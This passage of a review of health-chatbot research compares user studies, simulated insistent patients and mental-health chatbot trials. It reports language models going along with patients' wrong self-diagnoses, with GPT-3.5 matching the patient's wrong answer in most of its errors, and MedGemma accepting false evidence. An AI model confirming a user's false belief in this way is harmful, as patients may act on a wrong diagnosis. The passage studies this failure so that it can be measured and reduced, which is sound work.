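| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than those who chose their own source. The models could nearly always identify a relevant condition, so the main problem was in the conversation. Users may leave out an important symptom, for example, or fail to recognise the best suggestion among several.

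All three models were general-purpose, so the study cannot show whether a specialised chatbot would do better. Perfect medical knowledge would have raised the models' own score for identifying conditions by only about five percentage points, whereas their users scored about 60 points lower than the models did alone. Training a chatbot to ask better questions and give one clear recommendation might therefore help more than training it on medical textbooks. The models had more room to improve in choosing a course of action, where they were right only 56.3% of the time on their own.

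The participants were imagining an illness. People with real symptoms might describe them better or ask more questions, but they might also be frightened or confused. Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers, argues that AI systems need testing with "diverse, real users" before people rely on them for healthcare.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with prompts that researchers had written. Their tests therefore resemble the half of the Oxford study that tested models alone, and may not predict what happens when patients describe their own symptoms. They also tested only the finished product, so their results cannot show how OpenAI's changes for health affected the underlying model.

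### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who have already decided what is wrong with them, using GPT-4o mini to play the patient in 1,273 cases from MedQA. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the other version, the patient favoured a plausible but wrong answer, emphasised whatever seemed to support it, and played down the contradictory facts without omitting them.

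Six general-purpose models each had three rounds of conversation with the patient and then chose one of four answers. In a second experiment, the same models held the conversation, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini read the transcript and chose the answer. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, neutral patient | Correct, insistent patient | Fall in points | Fall when o1-mini chose the answer |
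|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | 14.8 |

When the patient was insistent, GPT-3.5 did no better than random guessing, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's preferred answer. Even for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share was 47%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Zuo and colleagues regard these errors as distorted reasoning, not simple hallucination. The effect on the patient would be similar, however, because the chatbot would be confirming a false diagnosis.

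Instructing the models to resist the patient's influence had little effect. Telling them to look for bias in the patient's account improved some scores and lowered others. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects worked better, but raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points.

Zuo and colleagues report that when o1-mini answered from transcripts of other models' conversations with mistaken patients, it recovered about 90% to 139% of the lost accuracy for every model except GPT-4o. These figures overstate its resistance to the patient's influence, because o1-mini was also more accurate with neutral patients. Its accuracy was still 5.5 to 14.8 points lower with mistaken patients than with neutral ones. When o1-mini held the conversation itself, its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. The first model's questions and replies had probably reinforced the patient's mistake before o1-mini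 saw the transcript.

The study tested only older, general-purpose models, and its patients were simulated. These simulated patients used medical terms and never changed their minds, so most real conversations would probably be less misleading. Medical training might help a model resist a false diagnosis, but that would need a separate test. In earlier tests, MedGemma accepted false evidence as readily as its base model, and its smaller version rarely rejected questions that contained a false assumption.

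### Follow-up, false statements and social groups

The trials followed users only briefly, for eight weeks with Therabot, three with ChatMind and two with Woebot. Depression often returns after months or years, so these trials cannot show whether the benefits last. They also cannot show whether people come to rely on a chatbot instead of seeking treatment, or whether the chatbot makes more mistakes as conversations grow longer.

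None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed used a validated measure of hallucination, failed crisis responses or bias. Only a few adapted their chatbot to a particular culture or tested it with diverse groups. Five studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which was a sensible precaution but leaves less evidence about the people for whom a bad reply could be most dangerous.

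The Therabot and Woebot trials included people from several racial groups, but their main results are averages across all participants. In the Therabot trial, about 53% of participants were non-Hispanic white and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. If the chatbot worked less well for people with less education, the average might not show it.

The Woebot trial also left a gap in language, because it admitted only people who could read and write English. When one participant wrote in Spanish, the chatbot replied in Spanish three times, and the researchers recorded this as undesired behaviour. Their caution was reasonable if they had tested the safeguards only in English. But a chatbot that answers only in English gives less help to people who find it easier to describe their distress in another language.

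Researchers could fill some of these gaps without recruiting more patients. Therabot's staff checked every reply, and Woebot's team reviewed all 2,207 of Woebot's replies. These reviewers could also have marked false statements and compared how often they occurred in different groups of users. To find out whether specialising the model helped, researchers would need to give the base model to a third group and check its replies in the same way.
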